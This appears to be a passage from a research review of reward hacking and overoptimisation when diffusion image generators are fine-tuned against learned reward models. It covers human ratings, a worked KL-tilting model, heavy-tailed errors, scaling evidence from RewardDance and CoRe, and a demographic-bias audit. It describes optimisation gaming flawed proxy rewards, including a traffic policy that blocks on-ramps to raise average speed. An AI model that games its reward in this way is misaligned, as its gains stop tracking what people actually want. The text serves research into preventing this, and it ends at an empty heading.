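Human ratings are rarer and vary greatly in quality. The most informative come from *The Image as Its Own Reward* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), for which twelve expert raters made 12,000 pairwise judgments, with separate questions about aesthetics, match with the prompt, and image quality, including distortions. Tuning Stable Diffusion 3 with Flow-GRPO raised its PickScore from 21.70 to 22.82, but the raters judged the tuned model's image quality to be lower than the original's. Training on lettering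 raised its accuracy from 0.58 to 0.91, but the raters found both aesthetics and image quality worse.

Those ratings seem to conflict with the DeQA score, which rose slightly in Flow-GRPO's PickScore run without a KL penalty. The generators were different versions of Stable Diffusion, so the results are only loosely comparable, but DeQA's near-chance result on broken images is a reason to trust the human ratings more. Mao and colleagues' method reached almost the same PickScore as Flow-GRPO, 22.78, and won 70% of the quality comparisons against it. People can therefore see a clear difference between two generators with nearly equal proxy rewards. The researchers were testing their own method, and they calibrated the raters and resolved inconsistent answers, so an independent replication would be valuable.

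Other human studies are more favourable to reward training. Annotators for *Z-Reward* (2026) rated images blind as better than, the same as or worse than the baseline, and their ratings agreed with the rise in reward. In Yan and colleagues' small user study, people preferred images from generators tuned with SGPO to images from the same generators untuned or tuned with Flow-GRPO or DDPO. *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) found quality loss, excessive stylisation and reduced diversity in existing methods. Double-blind votes favoured the paper's alternative, according to NVIDIA's project page. The human evaluation in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026) had only one annotator, who was one of the paper's authors.

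These results are consistent with one another. A well-chosen reward, or a run stopped in time, can improve images by people's standards, and a PickScore run can make them worse. But the human comparisons are mostly between finished models, so they can show that a run ended badly without showing when the images began to get worse. The onset times in the table therefore come from automatic scores and from researchers looking at their own samples.

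## Theory: why a flawed score helps at first and harms later

A short calculation predicts that image quality will first improve and then decline with any reward model that is right about most images and badly wrong about a few rare ones. The calculation also separates two easily confused claims, that a flawed reward causes the harm and that the reward alone determines how good the images can get.

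### The generator that a KL penalty aims for

*Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF* writes the usual training objective for a diffusion model as the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the finished images of the fine-tuned and reference models. Take a single prompt. Let $p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)$ be the probability that the reference model makes image $x$, and $p(x)$ the probability after fine-tuning. Training then seeks

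$$\max_p\ \sum_x p(x)\,r(x) \;-\; \beta \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)}$$

The probabilities must add up to 1, so the derivative for each image includes a constant $\mu$ (a Lagrange multiplier) that enforces this. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$r(x) - \beta\Big(\log\frac{p(x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)} + 1\Big) - \mu = 0$$

and solving for $p(x)$ gives

$$p_\lambda(x) = \frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\,e^{\lambda r(x)}}{Z}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{\beta}$$

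where $Z$ rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The ideal fine-tuned generator multiplies each image's old probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, an operation known as exponential tilting. An image that scores one point more than another gains on it by a factor of $e^\lambda$, while two images with equal scores keep their old odds. A weak penalty means a large $\lambda$, so $\lambda$ measures optimisation pressure.

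Longer training can also be treated as higher pressure. Suppose that each update multiplies every image's probability by $e^{\eta r(x)}$ and rescales. After $n$ updates the factor is $e^{n\eta r(x)}$, which gives the penalised optimum with $\lambda = n\eta$. Real updates change a network's weights and are much messier, but Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found a similar pattern in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. True reward depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point, so a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

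### Three kinds of image

Suppose that for some prompt the reference model makes three kinds of image:

- ordinary images, with probability 0.899, proxy reward 0 and true quality 0
- good images, with probability 0.1, proxy reward 1 and true quality 1
- exploits, with probability 0.001, proxy reward 2 and true quality −2

The reward model is right about the first two kinds and badly wrong about the third. Tilting gives these results:

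| Pressure λ | Ordinary | Good | Exploits | Mean proxy reward | Mean true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.9% | 10.0% | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 76.3% | 23.1% | 0.6% | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 53.1% | 43.7% | 3.2% | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 2.5 | 39.7% | 53.8% | 6.6% | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 27.2% | 60.7% | 12.2% | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 9.6% | 58.5% | 31.9% | 1.22 | −0.05 |
| 5 | 2.4% | 39.3% | 58.3% | 1.56 | −0.77 |

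The harm comes late because exploits start out a hundred times rarer than good images. The ratio of exploits to good images grows as $e^\lambda$ from the start, as does the ratio of good images to ordinary ones, so exploits become more common than good images only after $\lambda = \ln 100 \approx 4.6$. Up to about $\lambda = 3.7$, most of the added reward comes from replacing ordinary images with good ones, which is a real improvement.

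The proxy reward gives no warning. Under tilting, its slope equals its variance across the generator's images, so it can't fall. In this example it climbs four times as fast at $\lambda = 3.5$ as at the start, when true quality is already dropping. The slope of true quality $q$ has a similar form:

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_\lambda[q] = \mathrm{Cov}_\lambda(r, q)$$

True quality rises as long as it correlates positively with the proxy reward across the images the generator currently makes. This correlation is 0.91 in the reference model, falls to zero near $\lambda = 2.5$, and is −0.76 by $\lambda = 4$.

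A test on held-out pairs would miss all of this. When a pair contains two different kinds of image from the reference model, this reward model scores the better image higher 98.9% of the time, but among images the generator makes at $\lambda = 4$, the reward model does so 21% of the time.

The example also shows how the everyday and formal meanings of reward hacking differ. Quality starts to fall near $\lambda = 2.5$, but the images do not become worse than the reference model's until $\lambda$ passes about 3.7.

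### What sets the ceiling

The highest true quality in the table is 0.41, although a generator that made only good images would reach 1. Stopping at $\lambda = 2.5$ gets the most out of this setup, and changing the setup moves the peak:

| Change to the example | Pressure at the peak | Highest mean true quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 0.41 |
| The reward model gives exploits 1.5 instead of 2 | 4.1 | 0.69 |
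| The reward model gives exploits 1, the same as good images | No peak | Approaches 0.97 |
| The reference model makes exploits ten times less often | 3.9 | 0.73 |

A better reward model raises the peak and delays it, as the reward-ceiling view predicts. The third row shows that it is enough for the reward model never to score exploits above good images, even if it doesn't recognise them as bad.

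But the last row shows a similar gain with the original, flawed reward model, where only the reference model was changed. The ceiling therefore depends on both the reward model and the generator, and two laboratories that train different generators against the same reward model should expect different ceilings. However, making exploits rarer gives only weak protection, because making them ten times rarer moves the point where they overtake good images by only $\ln 10$, or about 2.3 units of pressure.

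### Errors that do no harm

A reward model can be very inaccurate without ever causing a decline. Write the proxy reward as true quality plus an error, $r = q + e$, and suppose that across the reference model's images the error is independent of quality. The tilting factor then splits in two:

$$e^{\lambda r} = e^{\lambda q}\,e^{\lambda e}$$

The tilt acts on quality and error separately, so the error's factor cancels from the distribution of true quality. At a given pressure $\lambda$, the generator's true quality is therefore exactly what a perfect reward model would have produced. If quality and error are Gaussian, with variances $\sigma_q^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$, true quality rises by $\lambda\sigma_q^2$ and the proxy by $\lambda(\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2)$. When the error has nine times the variance of quality, only a tenth of the proxy's gain is real, but that tenth keeps growing as the pressure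 increases.

Such errors still have a cost, because part of the generator's movement goes into chasing noise. For a fixed KL divergence $D$ from the reference model, the gain in true quality is

$$\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}}\,\sqrt{2D}$$

More noise makes the line flatter without bending it downward. Gao and colleagues reached the same conclusion by considering the average quality of outputs with a given proxy score. Because true reward did fall in their experiments, they concluded that independent Gaussian noise couldn't be the whole explanation.

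The annotator disagreement described earlier is therefore not enough to explain reward hacking. Randomly wrong labels slow improvement, but a decline requires a more specific kind of error.

### Errors with heavy tails

One possible cause of the later harm is that the score is occasionally wrong by a very large amount. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly than exponentially as their size grows. It proves that when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, a generator can reach an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference model in KL divergence.

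When scores are heavy-tailed, a generator can raise its average reward while staying close to the reference model by producing a few images with very high scores. Suppose the reference model's scores exceed $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, so that they exceed 1,000 once in a billion images. A generator that exceeds 1,000 once in a thousand images gains at least 1 point of average reward, with a KL divergence of about 0.013. If it instead exceeds a million once in a million images, it gains at least as much with a KL divergence of only about 0.00003. With Gaussian scores, higher scores require more KL divergence for the same average gain. Scoring ten standard deviations above the mean in one image out of ten requires about 5.

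In this case, a KL penalty can't prevent reward hacking. Almost all of the generator's images are unchanged, so true quality stays the same while the average reward grows without limit. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Heavy-tailed reward errors don't explain reward hacking in image generators well. They would ruin a few pictures and leave nearly all the others unchanged, but the reported damage, such as oversaturation or a single repeated style, affects the whole output. The explanation also requires an unbounded reward, and rewards for lettering and object counts can't exceed 1.

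Direct evidence from language models also doesn't suggest that a few extreme scores cause reward hacking. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that scores on text from an ordinary chatbot looked roughly Gaussian. They also searched for token sequences that would get extreme scores. Using the best one in 1% of outputs would have produced a KL divergence of more than 13 units and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. A stronger search might find worse cases.

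### Errors that depend on quality

In the three-image example, the score is off by 4 points on the exploits and correct on every other image. This error is bounded, so its tail isn't heavy, but it still does harm because it falls on the worst images.

Even an error that averages zero at every level of quality can stop quality from improving. Kwa and colleagues give a case in which quality follows a standard Gaussian and the reward model is exact, except that it adds random noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the scores of middling images, those with quality between −1 and 1. An image can score 10 because its quality is 10, which is a ten-sigma event, or because it is middling and the noise raised its score, which is only roughly a five-sigma event. Almost every image with a very high score is therefore middling. Kwa and colleagues say the average quality of such images approaches 0 as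 the score rises. The limit should be 1, because the best middling images need the least noise to reach a high score. Either way, quality stops improving, whereas with noise independent of quality it would have kept rising without limit.

For the images to become worse than the reference model's, rather than just stop improving, the reward model's errors must favour bad images. Gao and colleagues think this happens because optimisation moves the model away from the reward model's training data. They suggest, for example, that if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model would learn to give longer answers higher scores, even past the point where more words help.

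Colour could have the same effect in pictures. Clark and colleagues found that training on HPSv2 generally made images more colourful and less photorealistic. If people comparing ordinary images tend to choose the more vivid one, a scorer trained on their choices can learn to reward vividness without any examples of pictures that are too vivid. This explanation is plausible but untested. Showing where the preference reverses would require human ratings at each level of saturation.

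### The curve in language models

Gao and colleagues measured the rise and fall in 2022. To avoid the cost of human judgments, they replaced human judges with a large reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and scored the results with the large one.

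True reward first rose and then fell. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ as the distance from the starting model, the reinforcement learning runs followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta_{\mathrm{fit}} \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta_{\mathrm{fit}}$ are fitted constants, and $\beta_{\mathrm{fit}}$ has nothing to do with the strength of a KL penalty. Gao and colleagues attribute the second term mostly to the move away from the training data. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta_{\mathrm{fit}} - 1}$. The formula brings true reward back to its starting level at $e$ times that distance, about 2.7 times as far out. In their runs without a penalty, $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, as the simple model in the previous section predicts.

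Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta_{\mathrm{fit}}$ and almost the same $\alpha$, so their peaks were higher and came later. If $\beta_{\mathrm{fit}}$ fell from a third of $\alpha$ to a quarter, the peak under the formula would be 2.7 times further out and twice as high. More preference data also helped, once there were more than about 2,000 comparisons. This is good evidence that the reward model matters, because nothing else changed between those runs.

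Gao and colleagues also tried best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Against the same reward model, reinforcement learning reached a higher peak of true reward than best-of-$n$ did, so their results don't show that only the reward model matters. The synthetic judge is another limitation, since a reward model trained to copy another reward model may share weaknesses with it that people don't have.

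The pattern doesn't require a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on preference pairs. It found that the same formula fitted the share of comparisons the model's answers won, as judged by GPT-4, with about half the error of a quadratic curve. These methods learn from a limited set of preferences, so they can still misjudge outputs unlike the ones in that set.

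Kwa and colleagues had found that rewards looked light-tailed. If errors were also independent of quality, quality should have kept rising instead of declining. They concluded that errors and quality were probably not independent, and that optimising for high error also brought out features that people dislike. They mention other explanations, including that OpenAI's reward models may have heavier tails than the open ones they tested.

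### Correlation that breaks under pressure

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this idea. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates with true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, which here is the reference model. This excludes rewards that were never any good, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. The rest of the definition matches the formal one given earlier.

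One example is a traffic simulation with a few self-driving cars among human drivers. The true reward is short commutes, and the proxy is average speed. On normal roads, higher average speed means shorter commutes. But a policy trained on speed learned to block the on-ramps, so that traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the cars on the ramps stood still. Human drivers almost never stop on a ramp indefinitely, so their behaviour would not have revealed the flaw in the proxy.

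Laidlaw and colleagues also prove how much of an improvement can be trusted. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the reference model, and $\Delta\tilde R$ and $\Delta R$ the changes in their averages after training, each divided by its standard deviation under the reference model. Then

$$\Delta R \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\Big(\Delta\tilde R - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\Big), \qquad \chi^2 = \sum_x \frac{p(x)^2}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)} - 1$$

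The chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2$, is another measure of how far the generator has moved. In the three-image example at $\lambda = 2$, the formula guarantees that true quality rises by at least 0.23 points, and the actual rise is 0.27. At $\lambda = 4$, the formula allows a fall of 0.15, and true quality falls by about that much. With a real generator, $\rho$ is unknown, so a developer would have to estimate it from human ratings of the reference model's images.

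The chi-squared divergence in this formula grows much faster than the usual KL penalty when some images become far more common. An image's contribution to chi-squared depends on the factor by which its probability has grown, while its contribution to KL depends on the logarithm of that factor. At $\lambda = 4$, exploits are 319 times as common as in the reference model. They contribute about 102 of the total chi-squared divergence of 104, but the KL divergence is only 2.7.

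If training penalises chi-squared divergence instead, the optimum multiplies each image's probability by a factor that grows in a straight line with its reward:

$$\frac{p(x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)} = 1 + k\,\big(r(x) - \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[r]\big)$$

Here $k$ is the pressure, and the formula holds until some probability reaches zero. In the example, ordinary images disappear at $k \approx 9.8$. By then 98% of images are good and 2% are exploits, so mean true quality is 0.94. With the same flawed reward model and a KL penalty, mean true quality could reach at most 0.41.

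The limit moves from 0.41 to 0.94 when only the penalty changes, so it can't be a property of the reward model alone. This is the clearest theoretical objection to the strong reward-ceiling view. However, the example is favourable to the chi-squared penalty, because exploits score only twice as much as good images and a linear factor gives them little extra weight. Exploits that were common, or that scored fifty times as much, would be a problem for either penalty.

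The chi-squared penalty's advantage over the KL penalty was smaller in practice. Laidlaw and colleagues optimised a language model against a small reward model and graded it with a larger one. The starting model scored 16.37, and training without a penalty reduced this to 9.16. Both penalties prevented this drop, with best scores of 16.81 for KL and 16.94 for chi-squared. None of the study's five environments involved generating images.

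### Would a perfect reward still be hacked?

Jena and colleagues argue in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that reward hacking is an unavoidable result of maximising expected reward, rather than the fault of defective rewards, and they offer a proof.

Their lemma concerns training with no penalty and a generator free to assign any probability to any image. The quantity to maximise is the average reward, $\int p(x)\,r(x)\,dx$, with probabilities that add up to 1. An average can't exceed the highest value being averaged, and equals it only if all the probability sits on images with that value. If one image scores higher than every other, the optimum is therefore to produce that image every time:

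$$p^*(x) = \delta(x - x^*), \qquad x^* = \arg\max_x r(x)$$

The symbol $\delta$ denotes a distribution with all its probability at a single point. The tilting formula gives such a distribution in the limit as $\lambda$ goes to infinity. By the same argument, a generator conditioned on a prompt produces only one image per prompt in this limit.

The lemma is correct, but it holds for any reward, including a perfect one. If $r$ were true quality, $x^*$ would be the best possible image for the prompt, so the lemma proves a loss of variety but does not prove a loss of quality. Jena and colleagues call the result reward hacking because they define hacking as producing only a very small subset of images.

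Clark and colleagues took the opposite view, writing that reward hacking points to deficient rewards. They were responding to a loss of variety in a model they had trained on an aesthetic score with 45 prompts, each the name of a common animal. The images improved at first, then collapsed into near-copies of one high-scoring picture. The lemma explains this collapse without assuming any fault in the score, so Jena and colleagues have the better argument on this example.

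They also explain why one attempted repair failed. Clark and colleagues tried dropout, which randomly disables parts of the reward model at each use, but even a rate of 0.95 didn't prevent the collapse. Averaged over all the random choices, a reward model with dropout is just another fixed reward, which also has a highest-scoring image. The lemma doesn't apply to a reward for differences between images in a batch, because such a reward doesn't score images one at a time. When Clark and colleagues tried one, the images differed more, but their aesthetic score fell and they could become overly stylised.

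The rest of the evidence favours Clark and colleagues. They report images that scored highly but looked worse, and when they trained on plain CLIP similarity, the similarity rose while image quality degraded after many steps. A perfect reward can't produce either result. Jena and colleagues found a similar problem. Their generators, trained with DRaFT on PickScore or HPSv2 without a penalty, consistently matched prompts less well than the untuned models, as measured by CLIP, and tended to produce cartoon-like images even when the prompt asked for a photo. A scorer that rates a cartoon above a photo when the user wanted a photo is flawed. Jena and colleagues also question how much reward models can learn from preference data, since the best ones match people's choices only 65–70% of the time.

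The lemma does not fully explain even the loss of variety, because it needs a single highest-scoring image. If many images tie for the top score, any mixture of them is optimal, as Jena and colleagues acknowledge. Rule-based rewards produce ties constantly. If a prompt asks for four giraffes, every picture with exactly four gets full marks for counting. Exponential tilting would leave the relative probabilities of those pictures unchanged and so preserve most of their variety. Yet Passaro and colleagues found that the average distance between images for a prompt roughly halved during Flow-GRPO training on GenEval. Some narrowing is natural, because the wrong images that training removes were varied too. But a fall by half suggests that the algorithm, or the way the network generalises from its updates, discards variety that the reward does not penalise.

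The lemma also doesn't show when reward hacking appears, because it describes only the end point of unlimited training. With any KL penalty, the optimum is the tilted distribution, which still gives some probability to every image the reference model could make. Jena and colleagues accept this, and most of their paper covers ways to keep the generator close to its starting point.

### Limits that differ from prompt to prompt

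The calculations so far concern one prompt, but a real generator trains on thousands, usually under similar pressure. Suppose a second prompt is like the three-image example except that exploits are ten times rarer. Its best pressure is 3.9, where its true quality reaches 0.73. At that pressure, the original prompt's true quality is 0.01, below its starting value of 0.10. Any single pressure therefore pushes the original prompt too far or the second prompt not far enough.

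In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026), Ba and colleagues attribute reward hacking largely to pushing every prompt towards the same reward target. They argue that each prompt has its own highest reward that an acceptable image can reach, so a shared target pushes some prompts past that limit, where only unacceptable images can score higher. When they generated 50 images for each of 20 prompts, the range of rewards differed clearly between prompts.

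The formal version of their argument has a gap. It starts from the loss

$$L(x) = C - \sum_k w_k R^k(x)$$

where $R^k$ are the rewards, $w_k$ their weights, and $C$ the global target. But $C$ is a constant, so it disappears when training takes the gradient. Setting it to 10, to 1,000, or to each prompt's own limit would produce exactly the same updates. The generator overshoots because this loss always asks for more reward, and it would do so even if every prompt had the same limit. A target matters only if the push weakens as the reward approaches it, as with a squared distance.

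Ba and colleagues tested such a squared loss with a separate limit for each prompt and reward. With this loss, 10.8% of images scored better than the untuned generator's on all four reward models, and 6.7% scored worse on all four. With ordinary weighted sums of the rewards, 12.4–13.4% scored better on all four and 2.6–3.7% scored worse, so respecting each prompt's limit didn't help on its own.

Their full method did better, at 17.1% and 2.4%, but it also used a vision-language model to find exploited reward models and remove them from training. Without that step and a later stage that searches for higher rewards during training, only 7.4% of images improved on all four scores. Restoring the removal step alone raised this to 14.9%, so most of the gain on this measure came from removing exploited reward models.

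Clark and colleagues noticed that a generator trained on a mixture of rewards sometimes added rich detail even when the prompt called for a simpler style. If a reward model gives higher scores to more detailed images whatever the prompt, training will spoil a plain line drawing sooner than a crowded market scene, which has more room for detail. GRPO may widen such differences between prompts, because its advantage calculation magnifies small gaps in score.

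## Experiments that change the reward model and keep the algorithm

If the reward model limits quality, a better one should produce better images under an unchanged algorithm. Gao and colleagues found a similar effect in language models, where true reward peaked higher and later with larger reward models. Several groups have now run versions of the experiment with images. Most rated only the finished generator, so their results are better evidence about how good the images can get than about when they start to get worse.

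### From 1 billion to 26 billion parameters

ByteDance, which develops the Seedream image generators, ran the largest of these experiments. In *RewardDance*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) built reward models of five sizes from InternVL, a family of vision-language models, and fine-tuned the same generators against each.

Their reward is pairwise. The reward model receives a reference image, a new image, the prompt $c$, and an instruction $i$ that lists what to check, such as whether the right objects are present and the lettering is correct. The question is whether the new image is better, and the reward is the probability of the answer "yes":

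$$r = P(\text{yes} \mid x_{\mathrm{ref}},\, x,\, c,\, i)$$

The references come from the untuned generator, which makes up to 16 images for each prompt. The reward model compares these in pairs to find the best. The researchers also trained the reward model on written explanations from a stronger model, but fine-tuning the generator uses only the reward model's probability of "yes". The algorithm is ReFL, which uses the reward's gradient, so the results may not carry over to GRPO.

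Human evaluators then scored the tuned generators' images out of 100 on whether they showed the key elements of 240 prompts. In the table, "familiar" accuracy comes from 2,500 pairs held out from the reward models' training data, and "unfamiliar" accuracy from more than 4,000 pairs in the public ImageReward and HPS datasets.

| Reward model | Familiar accuracy | Unfamiliar accuracy | Seedream-3.0 score | FLUX.1-dev score |
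|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | – | – | 74.1 | 67.0 |
| 1B | 64.70% | 69.10% | 74.9 | 70.7 |
| 2B | 69.36% | 69.59% | 75.3 | 72.4 |
| 4B | 65.37% | 71.92% | 79.5 | 72.2 |
| 8B | 74.92% | 71.94% | 81.6 | 73.0 |
| 26B | 78.44% | 80.90% | 84.8 | 73.6 |

Replacing the 1B reward model with the 26B one added 9.9 points to Seedream's score and 2.9 to FLUX's. If each prompt either passed or failed, a score based on 240 prompts would have a standard error of about 3 points, so Seedream's gain is probably real, but the differences between neighbouring reward model sizes may not be. GenEval scores also improved, from 0.69 to 0.79 for Seedream and from 0.66 to 0.75 for FLUX. In text-to-video tests, raters preferred the generator tuned with the 1B reward model by a net 28% of comparisons, and the one tuned with the 26B model by a net 49%.

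This is the best evidence for the reward-ceiling view in image generation, but it concerns how high the ceiling is, not the later decline. Every run in the table ended above the untuned generator, even with the 1B reward model, so by this measure none of them shows reward hacking in the strict sense. The ratings also cover only how well the images match the prompt, which is what the reward models were told to judge, so a generator could gain ten points while its colours turned garish. Wu and colleagues leave aesthetics to future work.

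They consider accuracy on unfamiliar pairs the better guide to a reward model's value. Between the 2B and 4B reward models, accuracy on familiar pairs drops by 4 points, yet Seedream's score rises by 4.2. Accuracy on unfamiliar pairs never drops as the reward models get larger. Their view is plausible because fine-tuning produces images that the reward model has never seen, but these data can't establish it. Across the five reward models, Seedream's score has a correlation of 0.89 with accuracy on unfamiliar pairs and 0.82 with accuracy on familiar pairs. FLUX's score correlates more strongly with accuracy on familiar pairs (0.88) than on unfamiliar pairs (0.75), and ranking the five reward models by accuracy on familiar pairs gives the same order as ranking them by FLUX's final score.

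The generator also limits the result. The 26B reward model was 9 points more accurate than the 8B one on unfamiliar data, but FLUX scored only 0.6 points higher when trained with it. Part of the reason could be that the ReFL settings suited ByteDance's own generators better. A cleaner comparison is between the full Seedream-3.0 and Seedream-3.0 Lite, which has about a fifth of the parameters. Trained with the same 26B reward model, the full model scored 84.8 and Lite scored 67.3.

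How a reward model judges images also matters. With an 8B reward model, FLUX reached 70.8 using an ordinary pointwise score, 71.6 using a pointwise "yes" probability, and 73.0 using the pairwise version. Seedream reached 80.7, 81.0 and 81.6 respectively, and adding written explanations to the pairwise version raised its result to 83.6. That fell to 80.6 when the references were the two worst of 16 images instead of the two best, a difference about as large as the gain from tripling the reward model's size.

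### Does a spread of scores show resistance to hacking?

Wu and colleagues also conclude that large reward models resist hacking. They tracked reward variance over a sliding window of 1,000 training iterations. Late in training, the variance almost vanished with the 1B and 2B reward models but stayed high with the 26B model. They interpret the high variance as a sign that the generator was still exploring and had not collapsed onto uniform, high-scoring images.

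This inference is weak because the variance depends on the reward model as well as the images. A probability can't exceed 1, so scores bunch together as they approach it. Suppose a reward model gives four images log-odds of 2, 3, 4 and 5. The "yes" probabilities are 0.88, 0.95, 0.98 and 0.99, with a standard deviation of 0.04. A less confident reward model that halves the log-odds would rank these images identically, but its probabilities would be 0.73, 0.82, 0.88 and 0.92, with a standard deviation of 0.07. The larger standard deviation would make it look more resistant to hacking.

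The window also mixes different prompts, so a generator that always drew the same picture for a given prompt would still earn varied scores if some prompts were harder than others. Conversely, twenty very different pictures of a harbour could all deserve a high score. Measuring the perceptual distance between images generated from the same prompt, as Passaro and colleagues did for Flow-GRPO, would have tested variety directly.

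RewardDance also does not answer He and colleagues' objection that larger reward models remain weak on unusual images. Its unfamiliar pairs come from public datasets of ordinary generated images, not from a generator trained against that reward model for thousands of steps. Even on these ordinary images, the 26B model was wrong 19% of the time. To settle the question, researchers would have to collect human comparisons of images from late in training and check whether larger reward models agree with them more often.

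### Accuracy and time to collapse

*CoRe* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026), a study of video generation, comes closer to that test. The researchers fine-tuned Wan2.1, a 1.3-billion-parameter video generator, against reward models that take the generator's internal features as input and score a video while it is still noisy. They built four versions of the reward model that used features from different depths, and counted the generator updates until fewer than 30% of its videos contained clear motion.

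| Depth of features (block) | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Correlation with image quality of generated videos | Updates before collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 71.6% | 0.37 | 290 |
| 4 | 68.2% | 0.41 | 420 |
| 12 | 74.1% | 0.43 | 510 |
| 8 | 76.4% | 0.54 | 850 |

The most accurate reward model lasted almost three times as long as the one that failed first, as the reward-ceiling view predicts, though even the best reward model only delayed the collapse. Accuracy on held-out pairs ranks blocks 16 and 4 in the wrong order, while correlation with quality on generated videos ranks all four blocks correctly. This fits the tilting calculation, in which the relevant correlation is across the generator's current images. However, there are only four cases, and the depth of the features also affects how the reward's gradient reaches the generator.

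### Repairing known faults

Developers can also look for a particular mistake and remove it through training, as Hong and colleagues did for visual defects with ArtifactReward. Ba, Zhang and colleagues reported in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (2025) that scorers built on CLIP and BLIP give unfairly low scores to richly detailed images. They used a language model to expand short prompts, generated images from the longer versions, and scored those images against the short prompts. With Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, the average ImageReward fell from 0.955 to 0.914, but PickScore fell only from 22.034 to 22.012, so the fault is much less visible in some scorers than in others.

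Their explanation treats the CLIP score as a ratio of information:

$$\mathrm{CLIP}(v,t) \approx \frac{I(v;t)}{\sqrt{I(t)\,I(v)}}$$

Here $I(v)$ and $I(t)$ are the amounts of information in the image and the prompt, and $I(v;t)$ is the amount they share. Suppose a prompt contains 4 units of information and the image shows all of them. If the image contains 9 units in total, the score is $4/\sqrt{36}$, or 0.67. If extra background detail raises the total to 16 units, the score falls to 0.5. The formula is a heuristic, but it explains how a scorer that helps a weak generator match its prompts could make a strong one produce sparser images.

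Ba and colleagues built two replacement scores. An image gets the full ICT score once it contains what the prompt asks for, so extra detail doesn't lower the score. The HP score depends only on the image. For training, they ranked the detailed images above the images people had chosen in Pick-a-Pic, and those above the rejected ones.

They then fine-tuned the same generator with the same algorithm, DRaFT-K, against different scorers, and the results ranged from collapse to a clear improvement. Ten annotators compared images for 300 prompts and preferred the HP-tuned generator to the untuned one in 70.9% of comparisons and to the one tuned on PickScore in 61.7%. Training on plain CLIP similarity collapsed, and the GenEval score fell from 0.69 to 0.13. Training on PickScore gave the highest Aesthetic Score but lowered GenEval to 0.66, largely because colours were more often wrong.

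Annotators preferred images from the generator trained with the combined ICT and HP reward to those from the generator trained with PickScore in 71.4% of comparisons. The combined reward was nevertheless less accurate on pairs that people had judged, at 66.4% against 74.8% for PickScore. Ba and colleagues report a higher average accuracy for the combination, 88.8% against 79.0%, but two of the three kinds of test pair in that average include a detailed image that the researchers had designated the winner in advance. These results support the claim that the reward matters, but not the claim that its accuracy on existing preference pairs limits how good the images can get. One possible reason is that those pairs contain few images as good as a current generator can make, so a reward model can do well on them without identifying further improvements.

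The study doesn't report quality during training, so hacking might still appear with more steps. The same limitation applies to *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026), which flattens the reward model without retraining it, so that its output changes less abruptly, and trains the generator with gradients from this flattened version. When the generator was trained with DRaFT-LV against the original HPSv2.1, its HPS score rose while other scores and the visible quality fell. With the flattened version, all the scores improved. Some of the damage may therefore come from fragile gradients rather than mistaken preferences, at least for methods that use the reward model's gradient.

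Other faults may come from the preferences themselves. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, April 2026) audited several reward models for demographic bias. The audit kept the generator's weights fixed and adjusted the starting noise to raise the reward, so the results show the direction in which each reward pushes an image but not how far reinforcement learning would push it.

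In one test, the prompts named an occupation but no race, and the researchers chose starting noise that produced a person of a particular group. Among images that began with a Black person, a classifier labelled 86.1% as White after optimisation with HPS and 80.5% with ImageReward. The figure was 8.0% with PickScore and 10.4% with a control reward that favours only fine detail. However, PickScore raised the share of images flagged as sexual by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

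The generators and the optimiser stayed the same, so these differences must come from the rewards. The size of the racial shift is less certain, because the classifier matches CLIP features to photographs of people who reported their own race and might mistake brighter lighting for lighter skin. But Abdel Magid and colleagues also scored sets of matched images of people who differed mainly in race or gender, and HPS and ImageReward ranked White people highest on average, even for negative prompts such as "dishonest".

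The audit does not provide a corrected scorer, and a larger reward model might not help. If the annotators' choices contain these biases, a model that predicts those choices more accurately will also reproduce the biases more closely. A held-out scorer trained on similar choices would also fail to reveal the problem.

### A generator as the judge

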